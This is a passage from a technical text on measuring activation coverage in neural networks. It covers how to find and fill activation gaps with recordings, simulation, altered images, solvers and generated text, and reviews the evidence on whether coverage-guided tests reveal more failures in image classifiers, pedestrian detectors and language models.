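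The threshold check takes the least work because the engineer already has the test activations. If a unit counts as on above 0.25 and its highest activation in the tests is 0.24, a new test that reaches 0.26 would add hardly anything.

To check for a dead unit, the engineer works out the range of each incoming number and picks the values that make the sum largest. For the unit with the sum −2x₂ in the toy network from the first section, the maximum is 0, so the unit is dead. The check works less well in deeper layers. One unit in the toy network's next layer has the sum −v₁ + 4v₂ + 9v₃. v₁ can be as low as 0, v₂ is always 0 and v₃ can be as high as 1, which gives a maximum of 9. But no single input makes v₁ equal 0 and v₃ equal 1, and the true maximum is 8. These overestimates build up from layer to layer, so a calculated maximum above zero doesn't prove that a unit can fire.

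Recordings alone don't show whether a combination of activations is impossible or just rare. Suppose one unit fires on 10 percent of 200,000 frames and another on 20 percent, but they never fire together. If the two were unrelated, about 4,000 frames would activate both, so chance doesn't explain the gap. The network's weights may make the combination impossible, or the combination may be possible but rare, like Pei and colleagues' example of a red nose, which seldom appears in photographs. Finding out requires trying to construct an input that activates both units.

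### Asking a solver for an input

The toy network shows how an impossible combination differs from one that merely lies outside the permitted inputs. Its first three units have the sums a = 4x₁ + x₂, b = −2x₂ and c = x₂ − x₁, and for every input

a + 2.5b + 4c = 0

The three sums therefore can't all be positive, so no input switches on all three units. The other seven on/off patterns are possible if x₁ and x₂ can take any value. Within the permitted range of 0 to 1, only three patterns remain, and one of those occurs only at (0, 0). The second unit switches on only when x₂ is negative, so neuron coverage can't exceed two thirds in this range.

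Larger networks require a program. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes one that starts from an existing test and looks for a nearby input that switches on a chosen unit. The program requires every unit in the earlier layers to stay on or off as it was in the existing test. This reduces the problem to a set of linear inequalities, which standard software can solve.

For example, the input (0.2, 0.3) leaves the toy network's next-layer unit off, with a sum of −0.2. As long as the earlier units keep their states, that sum equals 8x₂ − 13x₁. The software has to find an input that makes the sum positive while keeping x₂ above x₁ and both values between 0 and 1. The input (0.2, 0.35) does this, with a sum of 0.2, so it is the new test.

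If the software finds no solution for one pattern of earlier units, the target unit may still be reachable under another. In the pattern at (0.4, 0.2), where the third unit is off, the target unit's sum is −4x₁ − x₂, which is never positive in the permitted range, so the target unit can fire only under a different pattern. Proving that a unit can never fire requires ruling out every pattern, and each additional earlier unit can double the number of patterns.

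### What inputs from the operating domain can reach

In *The Good and the Bad*, Gannamaneni, Akila and colleagues (2022) carried out this kind of exhaustive check on a network small enough to allow it. The network takes four pixel values and counts how many are positive. It has three hidden layers with 12, 10 and 6 units. The researchers trained it on 800,000 examples with pixel values between −1 and 1, and defined this range as the operational design domain. The network was right on 99.5 percent of 200,000 test examples from the same range.

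For each unit, they used the Z3 solver either to find an input that switches the unit on or to prove that none exists. They ran the search once with pixels between −1 and 1, and once with no limit on pixel values.

When the solver could use any pixel values, six inputs were enough to switch on all 28 units. Within the domain, five inputs switched on every unit that could be switched on. Some units in the second and third layers stayed off, and the solver proved that no input from the domain can switch them on. Pairs of units in neighbouring layers have 720 on/off combinations in total. Some of these were impossible for any input, and more were impossible within the domain. The solver needed 47 inputs to cover all the possible combinations in the domain, compared with 39 for any pixel values, even though the domain allows fewer combinations.

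The researchers then tried to reach the same units with 100 million evenly spaced inputs and 100 million random ones. Within the domain, both sets achieved the maximum single-unit coverage that the solver had established. When the researchers allowed values outside the domain, both sets missed some units that the solver had reached with six inputs. Coverage was incomplete in both cases, and the samples alone could not have shown that only the first result was the maximum possible.

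The inputs that raised coverage were also poor tests. In one run, the solver searched for inputs that would switch every unit both on and off, with no limit on pixel values. Seven of the ten inputs it produced were outside the domain. On each of these seven, the network's error was at least ten times the largest error on any training example, unsurprisingly, since it had not been trained on such values. Inputs inside the domain would have served the same purpose for most of the seven, so an engineer should restrict the search to the domain from the start.

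The experiment covers one very small network with an exactly defined domain. The researchers count about 316,000 units in the image classifier VGG-16 and 8.2 billion pairs of units in neighbouring layers, far too many for the solver. There is also no formula for deciding which photographs belong to a domain such as "city streets in rain". Still, part of the result must hold for every network, because inputs from the domain are a subset of all inputs and so can never reach more regions than the full set can. It is unknown how many fewer they can reach in a large network.

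### Why 100 percent is the wrong target

If the highest achievable coverage is unknown, a score of 80 percent could mean that the tests reach everything they can or that they miss a fifth of it. Aiming for 100 percent also favors invalid inputs. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that random noise covered more units of a trained image classifier than real images did. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) reports an experiment in which valid tests covered 69 percent of the units in a small digit-recognition network. Adding tests that the researchers' software rated as invalid raised this to 81 percent. Across eight networks, three test generators and four coverage criteria, the invalid tests covered at least as much as the valid ones in 72 percent of comparisons.

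A more useful denominator is the number of regions that a large body of valid data reaches:

relative coverage = (regions that both the tests and the reference data reach) / (regions that the reference data reach)

Suppose a criterion defines 10,000 regions, and the tests reach 6,000 of them. If a large collection of road recordings reaches those 6,000 and another 1,500, relative coverage is 80 percent (6,000 of 7,500). Real inputs can reach the additional 1,500, so the engineer should build tests for those first. Some of the remaining 2,500 may be impossible to reach, and others may contain situations missing from the recordings, so the engineer should report their number next to the percentage.

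For stated operating conditions, 100 percent coverage can be a reasonable target because experts can first write rules that remove the impossible combinations, but nobody can write such rules for the units of a large network. Stefani and colleagues developed their filtering method because European Union Aviation Safety Agency guidelines require developers to demonstrate complete coverage of the operational design domain.

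### Recordings, new data and simulation

The most realistic way to fill a gap is to search unlabelled recordings, as in the earlier check against the named conditions. People can then label the frames that land in the gap and use them as tests. Tags for weather, light or road type can narrow the search. Applied Intuition (2025), which sells testing software to developers of self-driving vehicles, describes tagging data to find conditions that the tests lack. The main weakness is that the recordings may omit the same conditions as the test set, for instance if the same few cars recorded both in the same city.

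If the recordings contain too few examples, the engineers can collect more under the conditions they have linked to the gap. They can't collect everything, so they have to choose. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, note that a coverage tool may suggest a combination such as sunny weather with snow and a rainbow because it would raise the score most. They recommend filtering the suggestions by how likely each combination is in real life and how hard it is to obtain.

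Sahu and Carlan then run the network on the new data and expect its measured performance to drop if the data are good tests. This is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses, but a test set of only difficult inputs doesn't show how often the network fails in ordinary use. Engineers should therefore store these tests separately from the random sample they use to estimate error rates.

Some situations are too dangerous or too rare to record, such as a child running out from behind a van. A simulator can produce any number of them, with the exact position of every person available. Some tools create these scenes automatically. In the conference talk *ODD boundary coverage*, Learnout (2026) presented software from the start-up Deontic that finds gaps and generates scenarios that cross the limits of an operational design domain.

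A simulated image may land in a gap just because it looks artificial. To check this, an engineer can rebuild several recorded scenes in the simulator and compare the activations on each real image with those on its simulated copy. Suppose a unit outputs 4.1 on a real street scene and 1.2 on the copy. A simulated image that lands between 0 and 3 is then weak evidence that a similar real scene would land there too.

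### Changing existing inputs

Changing images that already have labels takes less work. In DeepTest, Tian and colleagues changed the brightness and contrast of images, shifted, scaled, sheared and rotated them, and added blur, fog and rain. Combining these changes raised neuron coverage by an average of 100 percent compared with the original test images.

Adjusting brightness and contrast changes a pixel value p to αp + β. With α = 0.5 and β = −20, a pixel of 120 becomes 40. A pixel of 30 becomes −5, and the program has to raise all negative values to 0, so a street scene darkened this way loses the detail in its shadows. The scene also lacks the headlight glare and camera noise of a real night, so it tests only whether the detector can cope with dark pictures.

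Most tools that use such changes follow the same loop, which Guo and colleagues describe in their survey. A program picks a starting image (a seed), changes it and measures coverage. It uses the result to choose which seeds and changes to try next, and stops when coverage reaches a set level or the computing budget runs out. To fill a particular gap, an engineer can have the program measure the distance to that gap instead of overall coverage.

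Small changes can't take an image far from its seed. If no seed contains a wheelchair user, darkening and rotating won't produce one. A generative model can make larger changes because it learns to produce whole images from examples. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) describes DeepRoad, which uses a generative adversarial network to produce driving scenes in various weather conditions. In such a network, a generator makes images and a second network learns to distinguish them from real ones, and training improves both.

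The autoencoders used to measure latent-space coverage can also generate tests by decoding empty cells, but their training examples limit what they can produce. For instance, an autoencoder trained on few images of wheelchairs may decode an empty cell into a vague shape between a wheelchair and a bicycle.

### Optimising an input directly: DeepXplore

The least realistic method adjusts pixels until a chosen unit responds. Training a network uses gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would affect the error. A tester can instead hold the weights fixed and calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect the unit's activation. Repeatedly adjusting the pixels along this gradient increases the activation.

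In DeepXplore, Pei and colleagues combine this with a search for errors. They use several networks that perform the same task and look for an input that activates a new unit and on which one network disagrees with the others. The program tries to maximise

objective = [(sum of Fₖ(x)[c] over all k ≠ j) − λ₁ Fⱼ(x)[c]] + λ₂ fₙ(x)

Here Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to class c, j is the network that should disagree, and fₙ(x) is the activation of a unit that no test has activated yet. The constant λ₁ sets how strongly the search pushes network j away from class c, and λ₂ sets the importance of the new unit. The search runs as follows:

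1. Take a seed image that all the networks assign to the same class c.
2. Pick one network j at random, and an inactive unit n.
3. Calculate the gradient of the objective with respect to the pixels.
4. Adjust the gradient so that it allows only certain changes, such as making the whole image lighter or darker.
5. Add a small multiple of the adjusted gradient to the image.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until network j assigns the image to a different class from the others, then save it as a test.
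7. Continue with the next seed until neuron coverage reaches the desired level.

If there are two networks, with λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.5, a seed might have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90 and an activation of 0.1, which gives an objective of 0.95 − 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.10. If the search lowers the probabilities to 0.90 and 0.30 and raises the activation to 0.7, the objective rises to 0.90 − 0.30 + 0.35 = 0.95.

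The procedure needs two changes before it can fill a specific gap. It saves an image as soon as the networks disagree, even if unit n is still inactive, so the engineer has to add a check that the image reaches the gap. The objective always pushes the activation upwards, which doesn't help with an empty band between 0 and 3 in a unit that normally outputs between 3 and 7. To reach a value t within the band, the search should instead minimise (fₙ(x) − t)².

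More elaborate searches do not necessarily reach more regions. Gannamaneni and colleagues cite an experiment in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage and its Application to Test Generation* (Abrecht, Akila and colleagues, 2020), where simple changes to existing images raised coverage more than methods like DeepXplore did. Direct optimisation is perhaps more useful for checking whether a region can be reached at all. If it finds an input for the region, people can look at that input and judge whether anything similar could occur on the road. A failed search does not show that the region is unreachable, because the search may have got stuck.

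### Generating text for missing features

For language models, *Less is Enough* (2026) combines a reference corpus with generated text in a method called Feature Activation Coverage synthesis. It starts with a dataset that needs improving, the seed data, and a larger collection of texts relevant to the same task. The steps are:

1. Run both collections through the model and a sparse autoencoder. For each text, record each feature's highest strength on any token, and count the feature as present if this exceeds a threshold δ.
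2. Have a language model judge which features matter for the task, and ignore the others.
3. Subtract the features present in the seed data from those present in the reference corpus. The features that remain are missing.
4. For each missing feature, give its description to a text generator, have it write a few candidates and measure the feature in each one. Select one candidate that activates it strongly and one that activates it weakly.
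5. Show the generator this pair as examples and have it write more texts.
6. Keep the texts in which the feature exceeds δ, and from these select the strongest.

Feature Activation Coverage is the share of the reference corpus's relevant features that a dataset also contains. If a dataset contains 400 of the corpus's 500 relevant features, coverage is 80 percent and 100 features are missing. One feature in the paper's toxicity task responded to questions about whom to rob, and the generator wrote a question about what to steal from a rich neighbour. Showing the generator a strong and a weak example gave higher coverage than the feature's description alone.

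The subtraction solves much of the reachability problem. Every missing feature occurs somewhere in the reference corpus, so real text can activate it, and dead features never enter the list. The threshold still matters, because a higher δ leaves fewer missing features. The method also can't find a subject that is absent from both collections.

On toxicity detection, coverage had a reported correlation of 0.95 with the performance of models trained on the data. On an instruction-following benchmark, training on 2,000 generated samples led to about the same win rate as training on the 300,000 samples in MAGPIE, an earlier dataset. These are strong results for choosing training examples, but they do not show whether the generated texts would expose failures when used as tests.

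Several steps should change when the output is a test. A training set can tolerate some wrong answers, but in a test they make a correct model look faulty or hide a real fault. The rule of keeping only strong activations is also unsuitable, because it discards questions whose subject the model may have failed to recognise. For example, a tester should keep a generated question that clearly concerns drug interactions but hardly activates the feature for them.

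In the training experiments, Llama 3.1 8B learned more from texts it had written itself than from texts written by GPT-4o mini. For tests, however, a different model or human writers are safer, since the model being tested may write only the kinds of question it already handles well. The engineer must also keep the new tests out of any later training data, or they will measure what the model has memorized.

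### Checking that a new input is valid

Unlike a square-root program, which can reject a negative number, an image classifier for animals accepts a picture of a car and returns an animal. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, therefore define an input as valid if a person who knows the subject can confidently give it a label from the task. A valid image need not look realistic, since people may recognise a dog in a heavily altered photograph.

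The researchers ran five test generators and showed the images to 220 people, with two people judging each image. For handwritten digits and photographed house numbers, each tool started from the digit 5 and produced 100 images that the tested network no longer recognised as a 5. The table gives the share of images that were valid and the share of valid images in which people still saw a 5. Both shares leave out images on which the two people disagreed.

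| Generator | What it changes | Digits: valid | Digits: still a 5 | House numbers: valid | House numbers: still a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% |
| Sinvad | Latent factors of a generative model | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | Early layers of a generative model | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% |
| DeepJanus | A line drawing of the digit | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% |

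All five tools assume that the image is still a 5 and count any other answer as an error. People disagreed with that assumption for 91 percent of the valid house-number images that Sinvad generated, so most of the errors Sinvad reported there may have been correct answers. People would probably disagree less often across all the images these tools can produce, because Riccio and Tonella kept only images on which the network's answer had changed, and an image that has really become a 1 is more likely to change the answer.

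Having people check every image is expensive, so testers also use automated validators. These are typically autoencoders that reject an image if they can't rebuild it well. Two such validators agreed with people on 78 percent of images on average, but they made serious mistakes, both rejecting valid images and accepting invalid ones. On DeepXplore's digits, the better of the two rejected 60 of the 75 images that people accepted, and accepted all 18 that people rejected. DeepXplore often makes the background grey, and none of the training digits have a grey background. Both validators accepted every large photograph of everyday objects, including some that people described as showing no real object.

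These mistakes probably made an earlier estimate of invalid tests too high. Dola and colleagues used an autoencoder to judge tests from three generators and rated 42 percent of them invalid on average. When Riccio and Tonella applied the same kind of validator to DLFuzz's digits, it rejected 59 of the 99 images that people accepted as valid.

Dola and colleagues also built the validator into the search. They added a term to DeepXplore's objective that rewards images the autoencoder considers probable:

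new objective = DeepXplore's objective + λ × (probability under the autoencoder)

This produced 5.6 times as many valid tests for digits and 1.6 times as many for house numbers, and reduced the average time per valid test from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes. But the same autoencoder guided the search and assessed the results, so human judges might have found a smaller improvement. Such a term also pulls the search towards images that resemble the training data, while gaps often consist of images that don't resemble it. For filling gaps, it is better to use a validator to rank images for human review than to delete any.

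Limiting tests to images in which a person can see the pedestrian is also too narrow for a pedestrian detector. A night-time frame may contain a man in dark clothes whom nobody can make out. It is still a valid test, because the car can encounter this situation within its operational design domain and must not hit him. His position has to come from another sensor or a later frame.

### Finding the right answer

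After the validity check, each test needs a test oracle, which is a way to decide whether the network's output is right. The available oracles depend on how the engineer made the input.

People have to label recordings and newly collected images, and the cost limits how many an engineer can use. A simulator produces labels automatically. An image made by changing a seed image can often keep the seed's label, but the engineer sometimes has to adjust it. If the image shifts ten pixels to the left, the box around the pedestrian must shift too. If added fog hides the pedestrian completely, the image no longer tests whether the network detects a visible pedestrian.

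When the right answer is unknown, a test can check a relation between two outputs, known as a metamorphic relation. For example, Tian and colleagues require a car's steering to stay about the same when only the lighting changes. This check needs no label for either image, so it also works on unlabelled recordings. But it can reveal only inconsistency, so a detector that misses the same child in both the original and the darkened image would pass.

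DeepXplore's comparison of several networks has a similar limitation. If one network labels an input "car" and two label it "face", at least one is wrong, though not necessarily the one in the minority. If all three were trained on data without wheelchair users, they may all make the same mistake, and the comparison won't reveal it.

For language models, the way to check replies depends on which subject the existing tests miss. If the subject is dates, a tester can generate thousands of questions whose answers an ordinary program can calculate. Tests of polite refusal need a written rule about what the model should refuse and how, and people or a second language model must apply it to each reply. The tester should measure how often these judges agree before relying on their scores.

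### One gap of the pedestrian detector, from list to labelled test

The pedestrian detector's unit for upright human outlines outputs either 0 or a value between 3 and 7 on the 10,000 test images, so the range between 0 and 3 is on the list of gaps.

The engineer repeats the count with 5, 10 and 20 sections. The band from 0.5 to 2.5 stays empty each time, so it isn't an artefact of one boundary. In the training data, 80 of 100,000 images fall into this band, which shows that real images can reach it. At that rate, about eight test images should fall into it, and the chance that none would is about 1 in 3,000. The test set therefore probably lacks something that the training data contain. The engineer can't use the 80 training images as tests, because the network has already learned from them.

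The engineer next searches 200,000 unlabelled frames from drives not used in training. Of these, 150 fall in the band, but they come from only 14 encounters, since neighbouring frames show nearly the same moment. In nine encounters, a person stands half hidden behind a parked vehicle in poor light. Three show posters or shop-window dummies, and nobody can explain the last two. The engineer takes one or two frames from each of the nine encounters with a half-hidden person. The posters are also worth keeping as tests in which the right answer is "no person".

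Only one of the nine people is a child. Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues say in *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* that a test set with every combination of conditions is infeasible, so the engineer varies only distance and concealment, the two conditions that seem to explain the gap. The engineer's team places a child-sized dummy behind a parked car on a closed road at dusk, and photographs it at six distances with five degrees of concealment at each distance, for a total of 30 scenes.

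The detector unit's activation is in the band on 22 of them. On five others it exceeds 2.5, and on the remaining three it is 0, although the dummy's head is visible. These three miss the gap but should stay in the test set, because no response may be a worse sign than a weak one. If the team needs more variety in clothing and cars, it can simulate the nine recorded encounters, compare the simulations with the originals, and then add new simulated scenes.

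The dummy's measured position gives the right answer for the staged scenes. For the recorded frames, two people draw the boxes independently. They can also watch the next few seconds of video, in which the child steps out from behind the car. Before they start, the team has to decide whether a box should surround the whole body or only the visible part, since the two can differ by more than half for a half-hidden child. The finished entry for one recorded frame might look like this:

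| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Gap | Outline unit, 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Activation on this frame | 0.8 |
| Source | Unlabelled recording, from a drive not used in training |
| Conditions | Dusk, dry, street, child, half hidden |
| Right answer | One person, with a box around the visible part |
| Basis for the answer | Two people agreed after watching the following three seconds |
| Pass rule | The detector draws a box whose overlap with the labelled one is at least half of their combined area |

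## Whether filling activation gaps finds more failures

Staging scenes with a dummy and drawing boxes on recorded frames takes a lot of work. The work is worth doing only if tests aimed at activation gaps reveal more failures than the same number of ordinary tests would. Researchers have studied this question since 2019, mostly on image classifiers, and most of their results are unfavourable to coverage.

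Testing whether filling activation gaps finds more failures requires comparing test sets of equal size. If a detector fails on 2 percent of street images, 1,000 images reveal about 20 failures and 10,000 reveal about 200. The larger set also reaches more activation regions, so coverage and failures rise together even if the regions have nothing to do with the failures.

### Early doubts

Early support for neuron coverage came mainly from adversarial examples, which coverage may not have helped to find. DeepXplore, for instance, also searches for inputs on which networks disagree, and that search alone may explain the errors it finds. Li and colleagues raised this kind of objection in 2019. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner, 2022) summarises their objection as being that coverage offers no advantage over ordinary adversarial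 attacks, which find such examples without it.

Li and colleagues also tested natural images and found no correlation between a test set's coverage and its number of misclassified images. They suggested that the criteria are too coarse for adversarial examples, since an adversarial example can lie so close to an ordinary image that both fall into the same regions. They also suggested that the criteria are too fine for natural errors, which are so rare that most newly reached regions contain none.

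The result on natural images is the most relevant of the early findings, but a correlation between coverage and errors is hard to detect when errors are rare. If a network misclassifies 1 percent of images, a random set of 100 contains one error on average, but more than a third of such sets contain none and about a quarter contain two or more. This chance variation could easily hide a modest effect of coverage.

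Pavlitskaya and colleagues also describe a study of 100 image classifiers by Yizhen Dong and colleagues, which found that networks with high coverage were not necessarily more robust to adversarial changes. Robustness is a property of the network, so this finding doesn't show whether tests in the gaps would fail. The study also found that coverage criteria correlate with one another, which suggests that replacing one with another often changes little.

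### Test suites built to raise coverage

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, raised neuron coverage deliberately and measured what happened to the tests. They took two standard adversarial attacks and added a term to the quantity that the attack minimises:

new objective = attack's objective + λ × (distance of the layers' activations from an even spread)

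The new term favours images that activate otherwise silent units, and λ sets how much it counts. By varying λ and other settings, the researchers built 2,095 test suites of 100 images each, using eight networks that recognise digits, classify small colour pictures or steer cars.

They then correlated each suite's neuron coverage with the share of its images that the network got wrong. Eight networks, two attacks and four coverage thresholds gave 64 correlations. Only 2 were strongly positive (at least 0.7), and 33 were negative. Suites with higher coverage also tended to have less natural images, as measured by automatic scores. Of the 64 correlations between coverage and naturalness, 44 were negative and only 1 was strongly positive.

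The evidence on biased predictions is weaker, with 21 negative correlations and 3 strongly positive ones. Some classes activate more units than others, so a search for coverage can push images towards those classes. In a pedestrian detector, such a search might produce many crowded scenes and few empty streets.

The correlations with errors vary too much to support a general claim that coverage does harm. At thresholds above zero, the average correlation for each attack and threshold is between −0.08 and 0.09. For one network, ResNet56, five of the six correlations at these thresholds are between 0.52 and 0.59.

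The average success rate of the attacks fell from 65 percent without the new term to 35 percent at the highest λ. Part of this fall probably comes from giving the search two competing goals, which leaves it less freedom to pursue either. The experiment is good evidence against generating tests by maximising neuron coverage, but weaker evidence about natural images that happen to land in a gap. Harel-Canada and colleagues similarly warn against making coverage the objective, though they do not call it useless.

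### Comparisons with other ways of choosing tests

*Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, 2020) examined seven coverage measures on nine pairs of datasets and networks, controlling for test set size. Measures that count which parts of a network the tests reach showed no general link with the ability to reveal errors. Measures such as surprise adequacy, which compare a network's behaviour on test inputs with its behaviour on the training data, showed a link in more than half of the nine cases. Their performance was unstable and depended on awkward settings, but the result favours looking for unusual activation patterns over counting active units.

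*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated and extended a 2020 study by Yan and colleagues, using four image datasets and nine networks. It compared DeepHunter, which uses coverage to guide random changes such as rotation, blur and brightness, with two attacks that follow the network's gradients. The gradient attacks caused misclassifications significantly more often (p < 0.001).

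They also compared two groups of altered images that a network had misclassified. Only images in the first group activated units that no earlier image had activated. Retraining on the first group gave no significant advantage on any of 11 measures of robustness, with p-values between 0.079 and 0.487. This is fairly direct evidence that failures in gaps are no more useful for repair than other failures. The comparison does not show how often inputs in gaps fail, because both groups contained only failures.

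The number of misclassifications is also a poor guide to which failures a method finds. Yang and colleagues found that retraining on gradient attacks did not fix the failures DeepHunter found, and lowered accuracy on DeepHunter's images (p = 0.024). The two methods therefore seem to expose different weaknesses. For a pedestrian detector, blur from a shaking camera may matter more than a calculated change to the pixels, even if the calculated change causes more errors.

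DeepHunter's rotations and blurs might find failures equally well without coverage, so these results don't show that coverage is needed. Pavlitskaya and colleagues compared searches with and without coverage for person detection. They trained the YOLOv3 detector on 10,000 images of crowded scenes and used another 5,000 to search for failures. They changed the images' brightness, contrast, position and size, and also used adversarial examples.

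An altered image counted as a failure if the detector's average precision, a score that rewards correct boxes and penalises false ones, fell far enough below its value on the original. For the comparison, the researchers also required the altered image to have higher coverage than the original. The search found several thousand failures, and retraining on them raised average precision by a mean of 26 to 64 percent, depending on the kind of robustness. The researchers found no evidence that the coverage requirement helped.

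This study is the closest to the pedestrian detector case, but its coverage requirement compares each altered image only with its own original. Suppose an original activates 1,000 units and its darkened copy activates 1,010. The copy meets the requirement even if other test images have already activated the ten additional units. The experiment therefore tests whether activating more units per image helps, but doesn't show whether filling gaps in the test set does.

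### Errors and harmless noise in language models

In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven coverage criteria on six language models with 12 million to 7 billion parameters. They measured coverage on 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, then added either 5,000 altered texts that changed the model's answer (errors) or 5,000 similarly altered texts that did not (noise). For example, misspelling "How" as "Htow" left an answer unchanged, while misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" changed it.

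The next table gives the increase in coverage, in percentage points, for the models that generate text one token at a time, such as Llama.

| Criterion | After adding noise | After adding errors |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| k-multisection, 100 sections | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Neuron boundary | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| Strong neuron activation | 21.8 | 22.6 |
| Causal coverage | 0.1 | 0.6 |

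Causal coverage counts how many connections between units have an effect that the tests reveal. Over all 33 combinations of criterion, setting and type of model, harmful misspellings raised coverage by about 4.8 percentage points on average, and harmless ones by about 4.6. Ren and colleagues report a difference of 0.32 percent in the abstract and 0.28 percent in one part of the results, while the individual changes they list give an average difference of 0.23 points. By any of these figures, harmless misspellings fill almost as many gaps as harmful ones.

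Aiming tests at gaps helps little if inputs that cause errors are only slightly more likely than harmless ones to reach a new region. Suppose 5 percent of a tester's inputs cause errors, and 21 percent of those reach a new region, compared with 20 percent of harmless inputs. Of 10,000 inputs, 105 that cause errors and 1,900 harmless ones then reach a new region. The error rate among these 2,005 inputs is 5.2 percent, compared with 5 percent for inputs chosen at random.

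Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide how they created tests. They started with 1,000 texts, produced 10,000 altered versions by means such as substituting synonyms and changing tenses, and counted how many changed a classifier's answer.

| Guidance | Errors in 10,000 texts | Gain over random changes |
|---|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 1,589 | |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 0.15 points |
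| Neuron boundary | 1,815 | 2.26 points |
| Strong neuron activation | 1,801 | 2.12 points |
| All three together | 2,045 | 4.56 points |

The reported improvement is 4.56 percent in the abstract but 3.35 percent in the introduction. The results support the first figure only if it means percentage points and covers the three criteria together. Together, the criteria found 29 percent more errors than random changes did. Plain neuron coverage found only 15 more errors, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

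Part of the larger gain may come from altering texts repeatedly rather than from using coverage to choose them. When a text raises coverage, the guided search puts it back in the queue and alters it again, so changes accumulate, whereas the random search seems to alter only the original texts. With three criteria, more texts qualify for the queue, which could by itself produce more errors. A random search that returns equally many texts to the queue would separate the two effects.

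### The case for coverage

The same study contains the best evidence for coverage. Ren and colleagues compared a set of 5,000 different texts with two sets made by repeatedly making slight changes to a small sample of those texts. One altered set was the same size as the original and the other was larger. A criterion passed if it scored the original set highest and the smaller altered set lowest. On classification tasks, 26 of 33 combinations of criterion, setting and model passed, as did 18 of 22 on translation and summarisation. Random scores would put the three sets in that order one time in six.

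In 30 of 33 cases in a similar test, coverage rose as it should when the researchers doubled the number of texts from one class, and was higher still when half of the texts came from another class. Testers can therefore use coverage to detect when a large test set consists mostly of near-copies. This could help a team that records 10,000 frames on the same street, even if coverage can't show which frames the detector will get wrong.

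Finer criteria may also do better than plain counts. Causal coverage rose more for errors than for noise in all three types of language model, with p-values of 0.008 or less, although the differences were at most half a percentage point. The RACC criteria of Wei and colleagues, which use only directions linked to harmful requests, separate relevant prompts from harmless ones much better than neuron criteria do. So a criterion based on activations related to the failure in question seems more promising than one that covers the whole network.

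Another defence is that adversarial errors are a poor substitute for the failures that matter in operation. An attack on a pedestrian detector might change thousands of pixels by amounts too small to see. A camera on the road will almost never record that exact pattern, but it will often record glare, rain and half-hidden people. Adversarial changes can also leave an image close to its original in activation space, so they reveal little about thinly tested regions.

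In their critique of NeuraL Coverage, Kim and colleagues make the related point that research on coverage has hardly examined inputs that cause errors without being adversarial, and that a network should above all behave correctly on ordinary and borderline inputs. This weakens the negative findings of Harel-Canada and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Ren and colleagues. It weakens the early positive findings equally, because both sets of findings relied on adversarial examples. It does not affect the negative result of Li and colleagues, who used natural images.

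### Rankings that need not hold

Kim and colleagues also object to how researchers evaluate criteria. In their study of NeuraL Coverage, Yuan and colleagues decided in advance which of several test sets was better, then checked whether each criterion gave that set a higher score. For example, they assumed that adversarial examples should score higher than ordinary test images because they reveal more errors. Kim and colleagues reply that a set containing only extreme cases can reveal many faults and still leave most of the network's ordinary behaviour untested, so a low coverage score for that set would be correct.

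Another ranking assumed that ordinary test images are better tests than images with adversarial changes too weak to alter the network's answer. Kim and colleagues checked this with 101 mutants, which are versions of a network with artificial faults like those developers make. A test set "kills" a mutant if it reveals the fault. The ordinary images killed 44 mutants and the altered images killed 46. The difference is too small to show that the altered images are better, but the result shows that nobody can assume they are worse. They probably did as well because they lie closer to the boundary between two classes, where a small fault can more easily change the answer.

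Kim and colleagues' objection to rankings by diversity is less convincing. Yuan and colleagues assumed that 10,000 different images are more diverse than 10,000 noisy copies of 100 images. Kim and colleagues chose 100 representative images and found that noisy copies of them produced almost the same average distribution of activations as the full set. But similar averages do not imply similar variety, and noisy copies of 100 street scenes are the weaker test because they still show only 100 scenes. Ren and colleagues took their test of diversity from Yuan and colleagues, and their finding that coverage reflects diversity still seems sound for this purpose.

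Kim and colleagues recommend comparing test sets that each add new tests to the previous one. The larger set can never reveal fewer faults, so the ranking doesn't depend on opinion. They also recommend measuring success by faults revealed, ideally real faults made by developers, with artificial ones used until enough real ones are available.

### Rival guides to testing

Even if coverage finds more failures than chance, another signal might find them faster. *Fuzzing the brain* is a useful comparison because it defines failures as violations of physical safety limits. It tests networks that turn camera images into electrical pulses for implants in the retina or the visual cortex. A program can check every output against the limits, so the researchers needed neither labels nor adversarial examples.

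One limit concerns timing. Each pulse has two phases of p milliseconds, which must fit into one period of the pulse frequency f:

2p ≤ 1000 / f

At 40 pulses per second, a period lasts 25 milliseconds. If the network outputs phases of 15 milliseconds, the pulse would need 30 milliseconds and could not fit in the period. Other limits apply to the charge at each electrode, the total current and the number of active electrodes.

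*Fuzzing the brain* compares five neuron-coverage measures with six new measures based on inputs, outputs and violations, and with four simple baselines. Every method had the same running time, so the comparison accounts for the time spent computing coverage. The two best measures use the network's outputs. One divides each output's range into sections and rewards inputs that reach new sections. The other does the same with how close an output comes to a safety limit. Both found more violations, and more varied ones, than the random and neuron-coverage methods.

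The reported margin may be somewhat too large. The researchers tuned their own measures in short trial runs but took the settings for neuron coverage from earlier work. Their overall score also rewards variety among the outputs, which the winning measures directly promote. Still, the comparison shows why counting failures is not enough. One baseline kept making small changes to the image with the most violations. It found a very large number of violations, but they were so similar that they revealed little about the network.

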